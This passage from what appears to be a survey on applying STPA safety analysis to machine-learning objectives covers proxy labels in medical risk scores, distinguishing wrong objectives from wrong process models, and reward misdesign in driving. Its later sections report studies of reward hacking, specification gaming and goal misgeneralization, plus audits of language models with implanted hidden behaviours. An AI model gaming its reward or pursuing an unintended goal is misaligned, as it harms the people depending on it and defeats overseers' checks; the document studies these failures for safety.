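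Jatho and colleagues suggest finding such reactions by reversing the loop in which the score influences the doctor, then asking the same STPA questions with the doctor as controller. They connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. Reversing the loop can reveal behaviour such as doctors abandoning patients and pharmacists refusing service.

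The sociologist Liz Chiarello gives this account some outside support. Chiarello told St. Louis Public Radio (2024) that when a programme flags someone as at risk, the pharmacist's best option is to turn that person away. Chiarello also said the programmes are very good at reducing prescriptions, but "overdose is through the roof." National figures follow the same pattern. They do not show that monitoring caused the deaths, because illegal fentanyl spread during the same period, and Jatho and colleagues claim only that the figures do not rule out that possibility.

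The UCA table is less informative than the discussion. "Define Obj. Function" appears as a control action by the development team, and the table links it to ten of the 11 hazards, all except a leaked score. The choice of dataset has exactly the same ten links. Neither entry has a context, so a developer could not tell from the table what is wrong with the objective or how the problem differs from one in the data. A fuller entry might read:

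> The developer provides drug diversion as the target of the risk score when patients who cannot get a prescription may buy illegal opioids. [H2, H6, H8]

These hazards are under-prescribing, abandonment, and patients giving up on the medical system.

It is unclear how much credit STPA deserves for the finding. Jatho and colleagues acknowledge that others had already identified the mismatch, but argue that STPA revealed it in the first steps, whereas the earlier work took substantial research. But the team chose this system partly because researchers had already documented its risks, and a fault is much easier to find quickly after reading about it. A fairer test would use a system whose faults the analysts do not know.

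It is also unclear what the real scores predict. Jatho and colleagues had no access to the scoring system or its data and worked from manuals, training documents and published research. *Dosing Discrimination*, a law review article, describes the scores as estimates of a patient's risk of misuse, diversion and overdose. Some of the state manuals the team used also describe key variables as predictive of death from accidental overdose. If overdose is part of the training label, the mismatch is smaller than the analysis suggests. The team used STPA to identify the right question, but answering it would require knowing which label the vendor trained on.

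Even with a better target, analysts would still need to examine errors. Jatho and colleagues cite research by Kilby, who rebuilt a score from similar data. Of the patients with the highest 1% of scores, only 11% were true positives, and this group contained 37% of all the patients the score should have found. At that cutoff, for every 100,000 patients, the score would flag 1,000, including 890 false positives, and miss about 190 who needed help.

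The 2023 paper adds a study of police facial recognition with 32 UCAs, most of them about development. One control action is to define success in social and ethical terms. The table lists omitting this as unsafe because the model's performance may then not match what people want from it. Another unsafe action is to define the problem only after building the model. Choosing a label late is dangerous because the easiest choice by then is whatever the dataset already contains. In the prescription study, the team had found STPA's question about timing unhelpful for development decisions, but the late-definition example gives some reason to keep it.

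### Cost in place of need

The best-known proxy label in medicine is health care cost, used in a commercial algorithm that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that the algorithm predicted costs rather than illness. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally sick White patients and received lower scores. In the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to an article reproduced on Longterm Wiki. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

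Jatho and colleagues write that STPA "could reveal" this mismatch early in development, but they do not carry out the analysis. The short STPA below is a constructed example, not one from a published study. It uses the enrolment rule in the Longterm Wiki article, under which the programme automatically selects patients in the 97th percentile and above and refers those from the 55th to the 96th to their doctors for a decision.

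For software that enrols patients in an extra-care programme, the loss (L-1) is that a patient dies or becomes sicker for lack of extra care. The hazard (H-1), which can lead to L-1, is that a sicker patient is outside the programme while a healthier patient has a place. The unsafe control action (UCA-1), which can lead to H-1, is that the software does not automatically select a patient who is sicker than others it selects. In the loss scenario, the patient's score is too low because the developer trained the model to predict cost, and this patient has had less care than others who are equally sick. The developer chose cost because billing records contain it for every patient. The tests compare predicted with actual costs, so they do not reveal the error. The patient's doctor could still ask for a place but takes the score as a measure of need.

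The hazard is defined by comparing two patients because places for extra care are limited. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that the score is meant to find the patients who would benefit most from that care.

In this analysis, step four exposes the label. The analyst asks why a very sick patient has a low score and finds that the score measures something other than sickness. The earlier steps make that question possible, since the loss is about health and the context of the UCA describes how sick the patient really is. If the diagram includes the developer, the label appears sooner, in step three:

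> **UCA-2:** The developer provides future cost as the training label when some patients receive less care than others for the same illness. [H-1]

The corresponding requirement is to compare, before training begins, how sick patients with the same costs are across groups with different access to care.

A different analyst could follow all four steps and miss the problem. Each step offers a reasonable choice that would hide it:

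| Step | Choice that hides the label | Why it does so |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Losses and hazards | List unexpected spending as the only loss | Cost is then the right thing to predict |
| 2. Control structure | Begin the diagram with the finished score | Nobody in the diagram chooses the label |
| 3. UCAs | Write "when the patient's score is in the 97th percentile or above" as the context | A sick patient with a low score never counts as missed |
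| 4. Loss scenarios | Stop at "the score is inaccurate" | The score may predict cost very accurately |

The choice in step one is easy to defend, because these programmes exist partly to reduce costs. An insurer's analyst might list spending first and never list health. The choice in step three repeats the mistake in Gautham and colleagues' braking example, which used what the controller had detected as the context instead of the true state of the world.

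The choice in step four is perhaps the most tempting, because an ordinary check of the model would find no problem. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the model predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity evaluation would have accepted cost as a reliable measure and approved the model. An analyst who responded to "inaccurate" by asking for more data would get better predictions of cost.

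Much shorter methods can also find this error. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes a question about whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, from the Center for Applied AI at Chicago Booth, tells teams to state the ideal target before they touch the data. Both were written with the cost example in mind, so they benefit from hindsight just as the constructed STPA does. The checklist question is quicker for a team that already suspects its label. STPA also traces how the label leads to a particular harm, including the doctor who might have caught the error and the tests that missed it.

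Measuring how much a label distorts the scores requires data on illness as well as cost, so neither a checklist nor an STPA can do it. A small sample may be enough. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested possible labels, including total costs and active chronic conditions, on 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data, and reports that this sample was enough to pick the least biased label. A developer could run a test of that size before training the full model.

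## Can the analysis tell a wrong objective from a wrong process model?

STPA can list a wrong objective and a wrong process model as possible causes of the same unsafe control action, but it often cannot determine which one is present. A controller's commands depend on its estimates of what will happen and the weight it gives to each outcome. An error in either can produce the same commands, but the two errors need different repairs.

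### Two brakes with the same fault

A constructed example makes this concrete. Suppose braking costs 1 point and always prevents a collision, while a collision costs K points. If the controller estimates the probability of a collision at q, leaving the brakes off has an expected cost of qK, so the controller brakes when

$$qK > 1$$

The designers intend K to be 1,000, so the car should brake whenever the probability of a collision is above 0.001.

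Controller A estimates every probability correctly, but its developer trained it with K = 10, so it brakes only when the probability is above 0.1. Controller B has the intended K of 1,000, but its process model estimates every probability at a hundredth of its true value. It brakes when (p/100) × 1,000 is more than 1, where p is the true probability, so it also brakes only when p is above 0.1.

For both controllers the rule reduces to 10p > 1. They give the same command in every context, so no number of road tests will separate them. An analyst would write the same UCA for each:

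> The brake controller does not provide the braking command while the probability of a collision is between 0.001 and 0.1. [H-1]

In step four, the analyst can write one loss scenario in which the controller underestimates the risk of a collision and another in which it gives a collision too little weight. The underestimate belongs in the process model, and the low weight belongs wherever the analyst has placed the objective. Writing both scenarios may be enough during design, because the team can require both correct estimates and a correct weight. After a crash or a failed test, though, the team has to decide what to repair.

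A controller can also have both faults. One with K = 100 and estimates ten times too low has the same threshold of 0.1. Correcting only its estimates would lower the threshold to 0.01, which is still ten times too high.

### Why the repairs differ

Correcting Controller B's estimates lowers its threshold to 0.001, as intended. The same repair does nothing for Controller A, whose estimates are already correct.

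Better sensors would prevent some of Controller A's collisions. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians are waiting at the kerb and 20 of them will step out in front of the car. If the sensors cannot tell them apart, Controller A assigns each a 0.02 probability of stepping out, so it never brakes and hits 20 people. With a camera that detects posture, it might assign 0.15 to 100 of them and about 0.006 to the other 900. It would then brake for the 100 and avoid 15 collisions, but it would still hit five of the 900. A controller with the intended weight and correct estimates would brake for all 1,000, even with the old sensors, and hit nobody.

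Controller A would be safe only if every probability were close to 0 or well above 0.1. That is unlikely on a real street, where people change their minds or step out from behind parked vans.

The wrong repair can also appear to work. Raising Controller B's K to 100,000 would move its threshold to 0.001 and let it pass every braking test. But if another team later corrected the estimates, the car would brake at a probability of one in 100,000 and stop for almost anyone on the pavement. Multiplying Controller A's estimates by 100 would fix its braking but give false figures to any other component that used them, such as a driver warning.

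### What behaviour leaves open

The two brakes are a simple case of a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the task of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell identify degeneracy as a key difficulty, meaning that the same observed behaviour can be optimal under a large set of reward functions.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the underlying theorem. A policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

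$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R \ge 0$$

Here $P_\pi$ and $P_a$ are the matrices of transition probabilities between states under the policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount on later rewards. The term $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the policy's total discounted reward starting from each state. The inequality means that switching to another action for one step never increases that total. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it for any policy, because every action then gives a total of zero.

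Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, changes no decision. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can choose the environments freely can remove the rest with a few experiments. But they assume that the agent acts optimally in each environment, and Controller B does not, because its estimates are wrong. An observer who assumed optimal behaviour would see a threshold of 0.1 and infer K = 10 for both brakes. Changing the cost of braking to c would not help, since both would then brake when 10p > c.

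Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, illustrate the same mistake with a person judging a robot's route to a treasure. The person wrongly thinks the robot can leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, so they prefer a route to the left. A learning system that assumes the person's beliefs are correct will infer a large reward at the left edge. Marklund and Van Roy instead score each stretch of a route by the reward collected along it plus the value the person expects afterward. The person's mistakes about the future then affect the expected value, and the method recovers the right reward under two assumptions about the person's preferences.

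Their approach suggests that the two brakes could be distinguished by comparing outcomes that have already happened, such as one recording of a collision and another of 100 needless stops. Because both outcomes are known, the comparison depends only on the controllers' weights and not on their probability estimates. Controller A's weights favour the collision, which has a penalty of 10 points against 100 for the stops. Controller B's favour the stops, which have a penalty of 100 points against 1,000 for the collision. But a brake on the road never has to choose between these outcomes, and analysts cannot get a trained policy to compare them if it outputs only commands.

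In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a broader result by dropping the assumption that the agent is rational. They split a policy into a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into actions and accounts for all the agent's errors, including false beliefs. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce the same policy.

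Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation also fails, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. For example, a controller could award 10 points for a collision and 1 for braking, then always choose the action with the lowest expected score. It would brake in exactly the same cases as Controllers A and B, and describing it takes only a few changes of sign.

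An observer who knows an AI's goal may still be unable to predict its decisions from past behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), Bellot, Richens and Everitt assume that an observer knows what a medical AI is trying to maximize and that the AI correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. They construct two internal models that fit all the observed data. For patients whose blood pressure another drug holds constant, the success rates of the two treatments are 20% and 80% under one model but 80% and 40% under the other, so the models recommend opposite treatments. Bellot and colleagues also show that in other cases past behaviour is enough to rule out some decisions.

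These limits apply to an observer who sees only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann had human preferences in mind, and nobody can look up a person's reward function. The developer of a learned brake, however, has the reward formula and training data, and can experiment on the network.

### The right reward and a different goal

Reading the reward formula is not enough to tell a wrong objective from a wrong process model, because a policy can learn a goal other than the one its developer rewarded. Suppose a developer trains Controller C with the intended K and accurate sensors, but nearly every pedestrian in danger during training is at a marked crossing. The controller might learn to brake for crossings. It would then do well in training but fail to brake for a pedestrian elsewhere on the road, even though the reward formula is correct.

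Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which is when an agent in new conditions keeps its skills but uses them to pursue a different goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates it with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

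Even this result could mean either that the agent learned to move right or that it was still pursuing the coin, with a process model that wrongly placed the coin at the end. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, and in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. This fits a goal of moving right better than a false belief that the coin is beside the wall, although an agent still searching for the coin might also keep going.

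They also examined the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training. Across 950 images, a visible coin made no significant difference to its estimates. The estimates were highest just before the wall, but the policy continued past it. An engineer who used the critic to infer the policy's objective would therefore have got it wrong.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few counterexamples in training may not be enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and the rewarded goal and a substitute goal require different behaviour in a share α of training situations. A policy that pursues the substitute perfectly loses at most α from its average score. If α is 0.01, its average is within 0.01 of the best possible score, and training may stop there.

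In the experiments, a simulated mouse searched mazes for cheese or for keys and chests. Under standard training, it kept learning the wrong goal until about 10% of the levels distinguished that goal from the intended one in two of the three environments, and 1% in the third. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a safe rule of thumb.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested an alternative that concentrates training on the levels with the most regret, meaning the largest gap between the agent's score and the best possible one. An ideal version provably prevents the problem. The practical versions usually needed fewer separating levels than standard training, but one did worse on keys and chests because its estimate of the best possible score was wrong. The method also depends on the reward being correct in those rare levels, so it would not repair Controller A.

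STPA could help here because its UCAs list dangerous contexts, such as a pedestrian in the road away from a crossing. If a context is rare in the training data, the developer can add examples of it without first guessing which wrong goal the policy might learn.

It would be hard to guess which objective a component has learned. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, then offered them 276 pairs of objects in new mazes. For each agent, a simple ranking of the objects correctly predicted which of the two it would reach more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences that nobody had trained directly. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Colour mattered more in one of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, where an agent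 trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials.

Brown and Young also found that goals learned early in training could persist after later training on a different goal. If the same is true of brake controllers, correcting Controller A's K and continuing to train the same network might leave part of the old goal in place. Training a new network would be safer, though the evidence comes from small mazes.

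### Evidence that separates the cases

No single check separates all three controllers, but a combination can:

| Check | Controller A: wrong weight | Controller B: wrong estimates | Controller C: different learned goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read K in the reward formula | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Compare estimated probabilities with outcomes | They match | Estimates are 100 times too low | They match, if it makes any |
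| Replace the estimate with a true probability of 0.01 | Brakes stay off | Brakes come on | Brakes stay off away from crossings |
| Drive past an empty crossing | Brakes stay off | Brakes stay off | Brakes come on |

**The written reward** is the easiest evidence to check, and an analyst can use it to tell Controller A from the others in minutes. It helps less with a controller trained on labels, which may have no explicit K.

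**Estimated probabilities** can be checked if the controller has a separate perception module that produces them. If the car does not brake in 10,000 simulated moments when the true probability of a collision is 0.02, about 200 collisions will happen, but Controller B's estimates imply two. The same check is harder on the road because nobody can observe whether a car that braked would otherwise have hit someone.

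Many learned braking systems don't output such a probability. The network of Chae and colleagues outputs Q-values, which combine the chance of an outcome with its penalty. In the constructed example, the Q-value for leaving the brakes off would be −10p for both Controller A and Controller B, so even their numerical outputs would be identical.

End-to-end driving systems have a similar problem. They lack the clear interfaces that once let engineers test each module, as Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) point out in *Driving the Wrong Way*. GTRS, one of the models they studied, keeps some separation by giving each possible path individual scores for collisions, progress, traffic lights and other criteria. A team could compare the collision scores with simulated outcomes, then examine how the model combines them with the other scores. Designers who want to tell a wrong weight from a wrong estimate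 could build in this kind of separation from the start.

**Interventions on the inputs** work when the error in the estimates varies with conditions. If a controller underestimates risk only at night, its braking threshold will change with the lighting, which a low collision weight would not normally cause. Controller B's error is the same everywhere, so changing the scene would not reveal it. An engineer would have to replace the estimate inside the controller, as in the third row of the table.

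Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this on three driving models in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from each network where another vehicle would be one to four seconds later. They then altered the network's internal representation of that vehicle and used another probe to check whether the car's own planned path changed. The planned path changed in 36 of 59 cases for a model trained by imitation, 37 of 58 for one trained by reinforcement learning, and 40 of 64 for a model that predicts the paths of several vehicles.

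Most of these cases introduced a false prediction to see whether the plan would react. Only 16, 5 and 13 of them corrected a mistaken prediction, which is the test that matters for Controller B. If correcting the prediction makes the plan safer, the wrong prediction was at least part of the cause. If the plan stays the same, the objective may be wrong, or the alteration may have missed the information that the network uses. The probes were also coarse, with grid cells 12.5 metres wide. This kind of experiment is therefore better at confirming a wrong process model than a wrong objective.

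Jeon and colleagues also found that the imitation model's signal for the relevant area near the car became strong only in about the last second before a collision. An STPA analyst could record this as a process model that updates too late. In another test, the models drove worse when the researchers removed all the other vehicles, although an empty road should be easier. This suggests the models had learned to rely on other traffic as a cue, which is a fault closer to Controller C's.

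Interpretability tools are meant to identify what a network represents when it has no ready-made interface. Motzkus and Bernhard used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many components, few of them active at once, in the hope that each has a recognizable meaning. Some components responded to a car ahead, and at least one of these also influenced the traffic-light score, probably because cars often queue at lights. Switching off components linked to errors improved the driving scores. But some components may have no clear meaning, and Motzkus and Bernhard consider a complete dictionary of components generally infeasible.

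Another finding by Motzkus and Bernhard shows how an objective can cause a flaw in the process model. In a model called iPAD, removing the rear camera did not change the components' activity. They suggest that the model did not need this camera to do well on its training data. The braking formula of Chae and colleagues likewise gives a controller no incentive to track the car behind. An analyst who found that a brake had no information about following traffic would probably record the flaw as a wrong process model, and might add a rear sensor. Unless the objective also changed, the controller could learn to ignore that sensor.

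Tests on language models suggest that these tools may not reliably find an unknown goal. *AuditBench* (2026) compared auditing tools on 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them. Tools that query a model from outside did best overall, while tools that examine its internals helped with some models. Automated investigators sometimes failed to use relevant evidence from the tools. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that researchers usually implant such behaviours through narrow extra training, so it is unclear whether the tools would work as well on faults that arise naturally.

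The same kind of test would suit braking controllers. A team could train one with a low collision weight and another with distorted risk estimates, adjust them until they brake alike, and see whether analysts using a given tool can tell which is which.

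## What do direct tests of an objective find that STPA does not?

Direct tests show which outcomes a reward function ranks highest and how much risk it allows in exchange for a better score. With STPA, an analyst can record that a developer provides an inadequate reward function, as Qi and colleagues did for the learned brake, but the method has no step for calculating the scores that function gives. Some direct tests need only arithmetic, so a developer can run them before training. Others involve training an agent on a proxy and tracking a second score that represents the real goal.

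### Eight checks

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) sets out eight checks for reward functions and applies them to research on learned driving. The team reviewed 19 papers and studied 10 of them in depth, usually writing to the researchers for missing details. A collision appeared to be impossible in one of the 10, so the checks that involve a crash were applied to the other nine rewards.

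| Check | Sign of trouble | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving instead of its outcome | 13 of 19 papers, arguably 15 |
| Preference order | A worse trip scores above a better one | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving at too high a crash risk | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | Bad learned behaviour raises the score | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no term | No count |
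| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial and error | The developer tunes the reward until the agent behaves well | 8 of the 8 papers with a known design process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits details such as the time limit or discount | 9 of 10 papers |

A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing one of the others is a warning. An STPA team could find a missing attribute by comparing its list of losses with the terms in the reward formula, but the checks on preference order and risk tolerance need a calculation.

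The shaping check covers points for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as passing other cars or staying in lane. Nobody wants this behaviour for itself, so an agent can collect more points while driving worse overall. For example, one reward function in the review penalizes lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. A fuel penalty could also discourage a car from accelerating out of danger, but Knox and colleagues argue that fuel is a real cost, so with the right weight the penalty would almost never outweigh a collision.

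### A crash or a parked car

For the preference check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. They presume that everyone affected would prefer the parked car. Seven of the nine rewards score the crash higher.

The reward published with the driving simulator CARLA in 2017, for example, gives one point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, so wrecking the car lowers the score by as much as driving a fiftieth of a millimetre less. On a one-kilometre trip, a parked car scores 0, a car that crashes halfway scores 501 and a successful trip scores 1,003.

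This reward indirectly discourages crashes, because a crash ends the trip and forfeits the remaining points. That gives an agent a reason to drive safely if it can, but an agent that is certain to crash still scores better by setting off than by staying put.

### The indifference test

The other two rewards rank the crash last, but that doesn't show how much risk of a crash they allow. The indifference test finds the crash probability $p$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

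$$p\,G_{crash} + (1-p)\,G_{success} = G_{parked}, \qquad p = \frac{G_{success}-G_{parked}}{G_{success}-G_{crash}}$$

Here $G$ is the total reward for a trip. Knox and colleagues solve for the probability of success, which is $1-p$. If a crash scores −10, a successful trip +10 and a parked car 0, then $p$ is 10/20, or 0.5. Driving with a 50% chance of crashing therefore has the same expected reward as staying parked, and driving at any lower risk has a higher one.

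One of the two rewards comes from a 2018 paper on crossing intersections. The agent loses 0.01 points every fifth of a second, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes four seconds, which gives a return of 0.8. A crash halfway gives −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second time limit gives −1. So $p$ is 1.8/10.9, or 16.5%, and setting off has a higher expected return than waiting even if almost one crossing in six ends in a crash.

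The time limit has a large effect on this result. The same paper sets a 60-second limit at intersections where something blocks the view. A car that stays put then loses 3 points, and if the other returns stay the same, $p$ rises to about 35%. The reward therefore allows twice the risk where the car's view is most limited, even though the collision penalty is the same. An analyst who read only the list of reward terms would miss this.

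| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Success | Crash risk at which driving and parking tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 16.5% |
| Driving in crowds (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 3.8% |
| CARLA (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None: a certain crash beats parking |
| Highway driving (2019) | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 | None: a certain crash beats parking |

Knox and colleagues print a crash return of −515.71 for driving in crowds, but their formula gives about −2,342, which also matches the probability they report.

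Even the crowd reward, the strictest of the nine, has an indifference point of one collision per 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues compared this with a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17, which assumes that they crash 37 times as often as sober drivers of that age. A car at the crowd reward's indifference point crashes about 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than the teenagers', although one was designed for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.

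These figures depend on assumed speeds and distances and ignore the discount on later rewards, but better assumptions are unlikely to close a 2,000-fold gap. The rewards also date from 2017 to 2020, so current ones may be better. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that researchers put too little emphasis on reward design, including how to combine conflicting aims and allow for differences in region, weather and type of road.

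One practical argument for lenient collision penalties is that an agent crashes often early in training, so a realistic penalty could teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a developer can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the agent improves. Either would address the problem without leaving a lenient penalty in the final reward.

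### Training on a flawed score

The arithmetic tests only cover trips that someone has thought to compare. Pan and colleagues (2022) trained agents on flawed rewards in simulations that included road traffic and blood glucose control, and tracked a "true" reward that the agents never received. They varied the size of the network, the precision of its actions, the noise in its observations and the length of training. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true one. In some cases, the agent's behavior changed abruptly past a certain level of capability, and its true reward fell sharply.

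A safety analysis of a small network may therefore be of little use for a larger one trained on the same reward. In STPA terms, enlarging the network or training it longer is a control action by the developer, and it can be unsafe even if the reward formula stays the same.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reused several of these simulations and measured how far the true reward could fall. They compared agents trained on the proxy with an ordinary "base" policy, such as a model of human driving. The table gives median true rewards over five training runs, and higher (less negative) is better:

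| Simulation | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |

In the traffic simulation, cars controlled by a trained policy share a highway and its on-ramp with simulated human drivers. The true reward is based on commute time, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Among ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But the trained car stopped on the ramp and stayed there, which blocked the cars behind it and kept the highway traffic moving fast.

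A calculation shows why this scores well. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and five are on the ramp. If merging slows all 25 cars to 22 metres per second, the average speed is 22. If the ramp stays blocked, the highway cars travel at 30 and the ramp cars at zero, so the average is 24. The blockage scores higher on the proxy even though five cars never arrive.

In the glucose simulation, the true reward measures the patient's health risk, while the proxy puts weight on the cost of insulin. The trained policy tended to give slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, and these small differences together took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

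An STPA table for an insulin pump would probably include a dose that is too small, as the one by Rismani and colleagues does. But an analyst who considered doses one at a time might rate a slightly low dose as a minor problem. The analyst would not learn from the method that a cost term favors the same small error at every dose.

### Why training finds flaws that people miss

STPA analysts work from contexts that people can describe. The four types of unsafe control action make their search systematic, but someone still has to think of the ramp, the waiting cars and a driver who never moves. Training doesn't need such a description because it tries many actions and repeats whatever raises the score, including actions that no designer has considered.

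Training is very good at finding errors in a proxy. Suppose one behaviour in 10,000 gets a score that is far too high. A reviewer who checked 100 behaviours at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing it. An agent that compares scores tends towards that behaviour because its score is too high. An expert reviewer would do better than chance, but would still look for behaviour that seems dangerous, and a car standing still on a ramp may not seem dangerous.

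Laidlaw and colleagues argue that designers usually picture a range of behaviour and choose a proxy that works within it. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so nobody choosing average speed as a proxy would think of that case. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models, where a high proxy score correlates with real quality early in training but can later come from superficial features.

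Even in a very simple setting, an agent may find more than one flaw in a proxy objective. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent trained only on a proxy for cleaning a small grid found two ways to exploit the proxy without being steered toward either.

Training also misses some hazards, because an agent can exploit only what its simulator contains. For example, training in Chae and colleagues' simulation could not reveal the danger to a car behind, which an STPA team could find by asking who else might get hurt.

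Finding that an agent could exploit a proxy also doesn't show how much harm would follow. Researchers call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that a policy trained on a hackable proxy might still be beneficial. Chae and colleagues' braking system is probably an example, since it braked fully in unavoidable crashes despite its flawed formula.

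*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within a mathematical model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also shows that if designers limit the agent's capability enough, even a modest proxy can improve on present performance. These results fit the abrupt drops that Pan and colleagues observed. But they don't give the safe level of capability for a particular brake or insulin pump, so developers would still have to test for it.

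### Limiting how far training can go

Laidlaw and colleagues turned their explanation into a definition of reward hacking. They call a proxy $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r > 0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

Their remedy is to penalize the agent for reaching situations that the base policy rarely reaches. Training then maximizes

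$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{base})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

where $J(\pi,\tilde R)$ is the policy's average proxy reward and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their time among states and actions. $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ is the spread of proxy rewards under the base policy. The weaker the correlation, the heavier the penalty.

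With this penalty, the median true reward was −1.15 thousand in traffic and −47.6 thousand in glucose control, both better than the base policy's. A penalty on unusual single actions did not help in the glucose simulation, because a small change in each dose can lead to a very different glucose level.

These results use the best of several penalty strengths, which could only be picked using the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that a developer could not do this in practice. They train the agent against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their policies did better in these worst cases than those trained with the earlier method.

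One version of their method could be especially useful to a safety analyst. It treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars, and reports the weights that would hurt the trained policy most. Those weights indicate which features are most open to exploitation. An STPA team could then ask which loss a heavily weighted feature might lead to.

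The method still depends on an assumed value of $r$, and Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it. They settled on 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose after trying several values. The correlation also does not cover situations that the base policy never visits. The version with known features performed less well when the true reward involved a feature missing from its list, and STPA could help identify such features.

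### Where STPA can help

Testing a reward requires something to compare it with. The training experiments have a true reward only because the researchers chose one. In the glucose simulation, Pan and colleagues used the patient's costs as the true reward and health risk as the proxy, while Laidlaw and colleagues did the reverse. A developer who had a reliable formula for the true goal would train on it instead of a proxy.

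The preference check requires much less, because people only have to agree that one trip is worse than another. STPA can supply many such judgements. An analyst can turn each UCA into two short scenarios that differ only in the control action, then check that the reward scores the safe scenario higher.

Knox and colleagues suggest almost the same comparison as a check for loopholes. They take a trip in which a trained agent behaved badly, change it as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour, and compare the scores of the two trips. A developer who starts from UCAs could do this before training an agent.

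The list of losses can also expose a poor measure of success. Suppose a developer rewards the share of the route that a car completes. One car always stops halfway, while another finishes half its trips and declines the rest before setting off. Both average 50%, but Knox and colleagues would much prefer the car that sometimes declines. An STPA team that listed a stranded passenger as a loss would have a reason to score the two differently.

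*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which summarizes many comparisons by measuring how closely a reward's ranking matches a person's. If there are no ties, the coefficient is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs.

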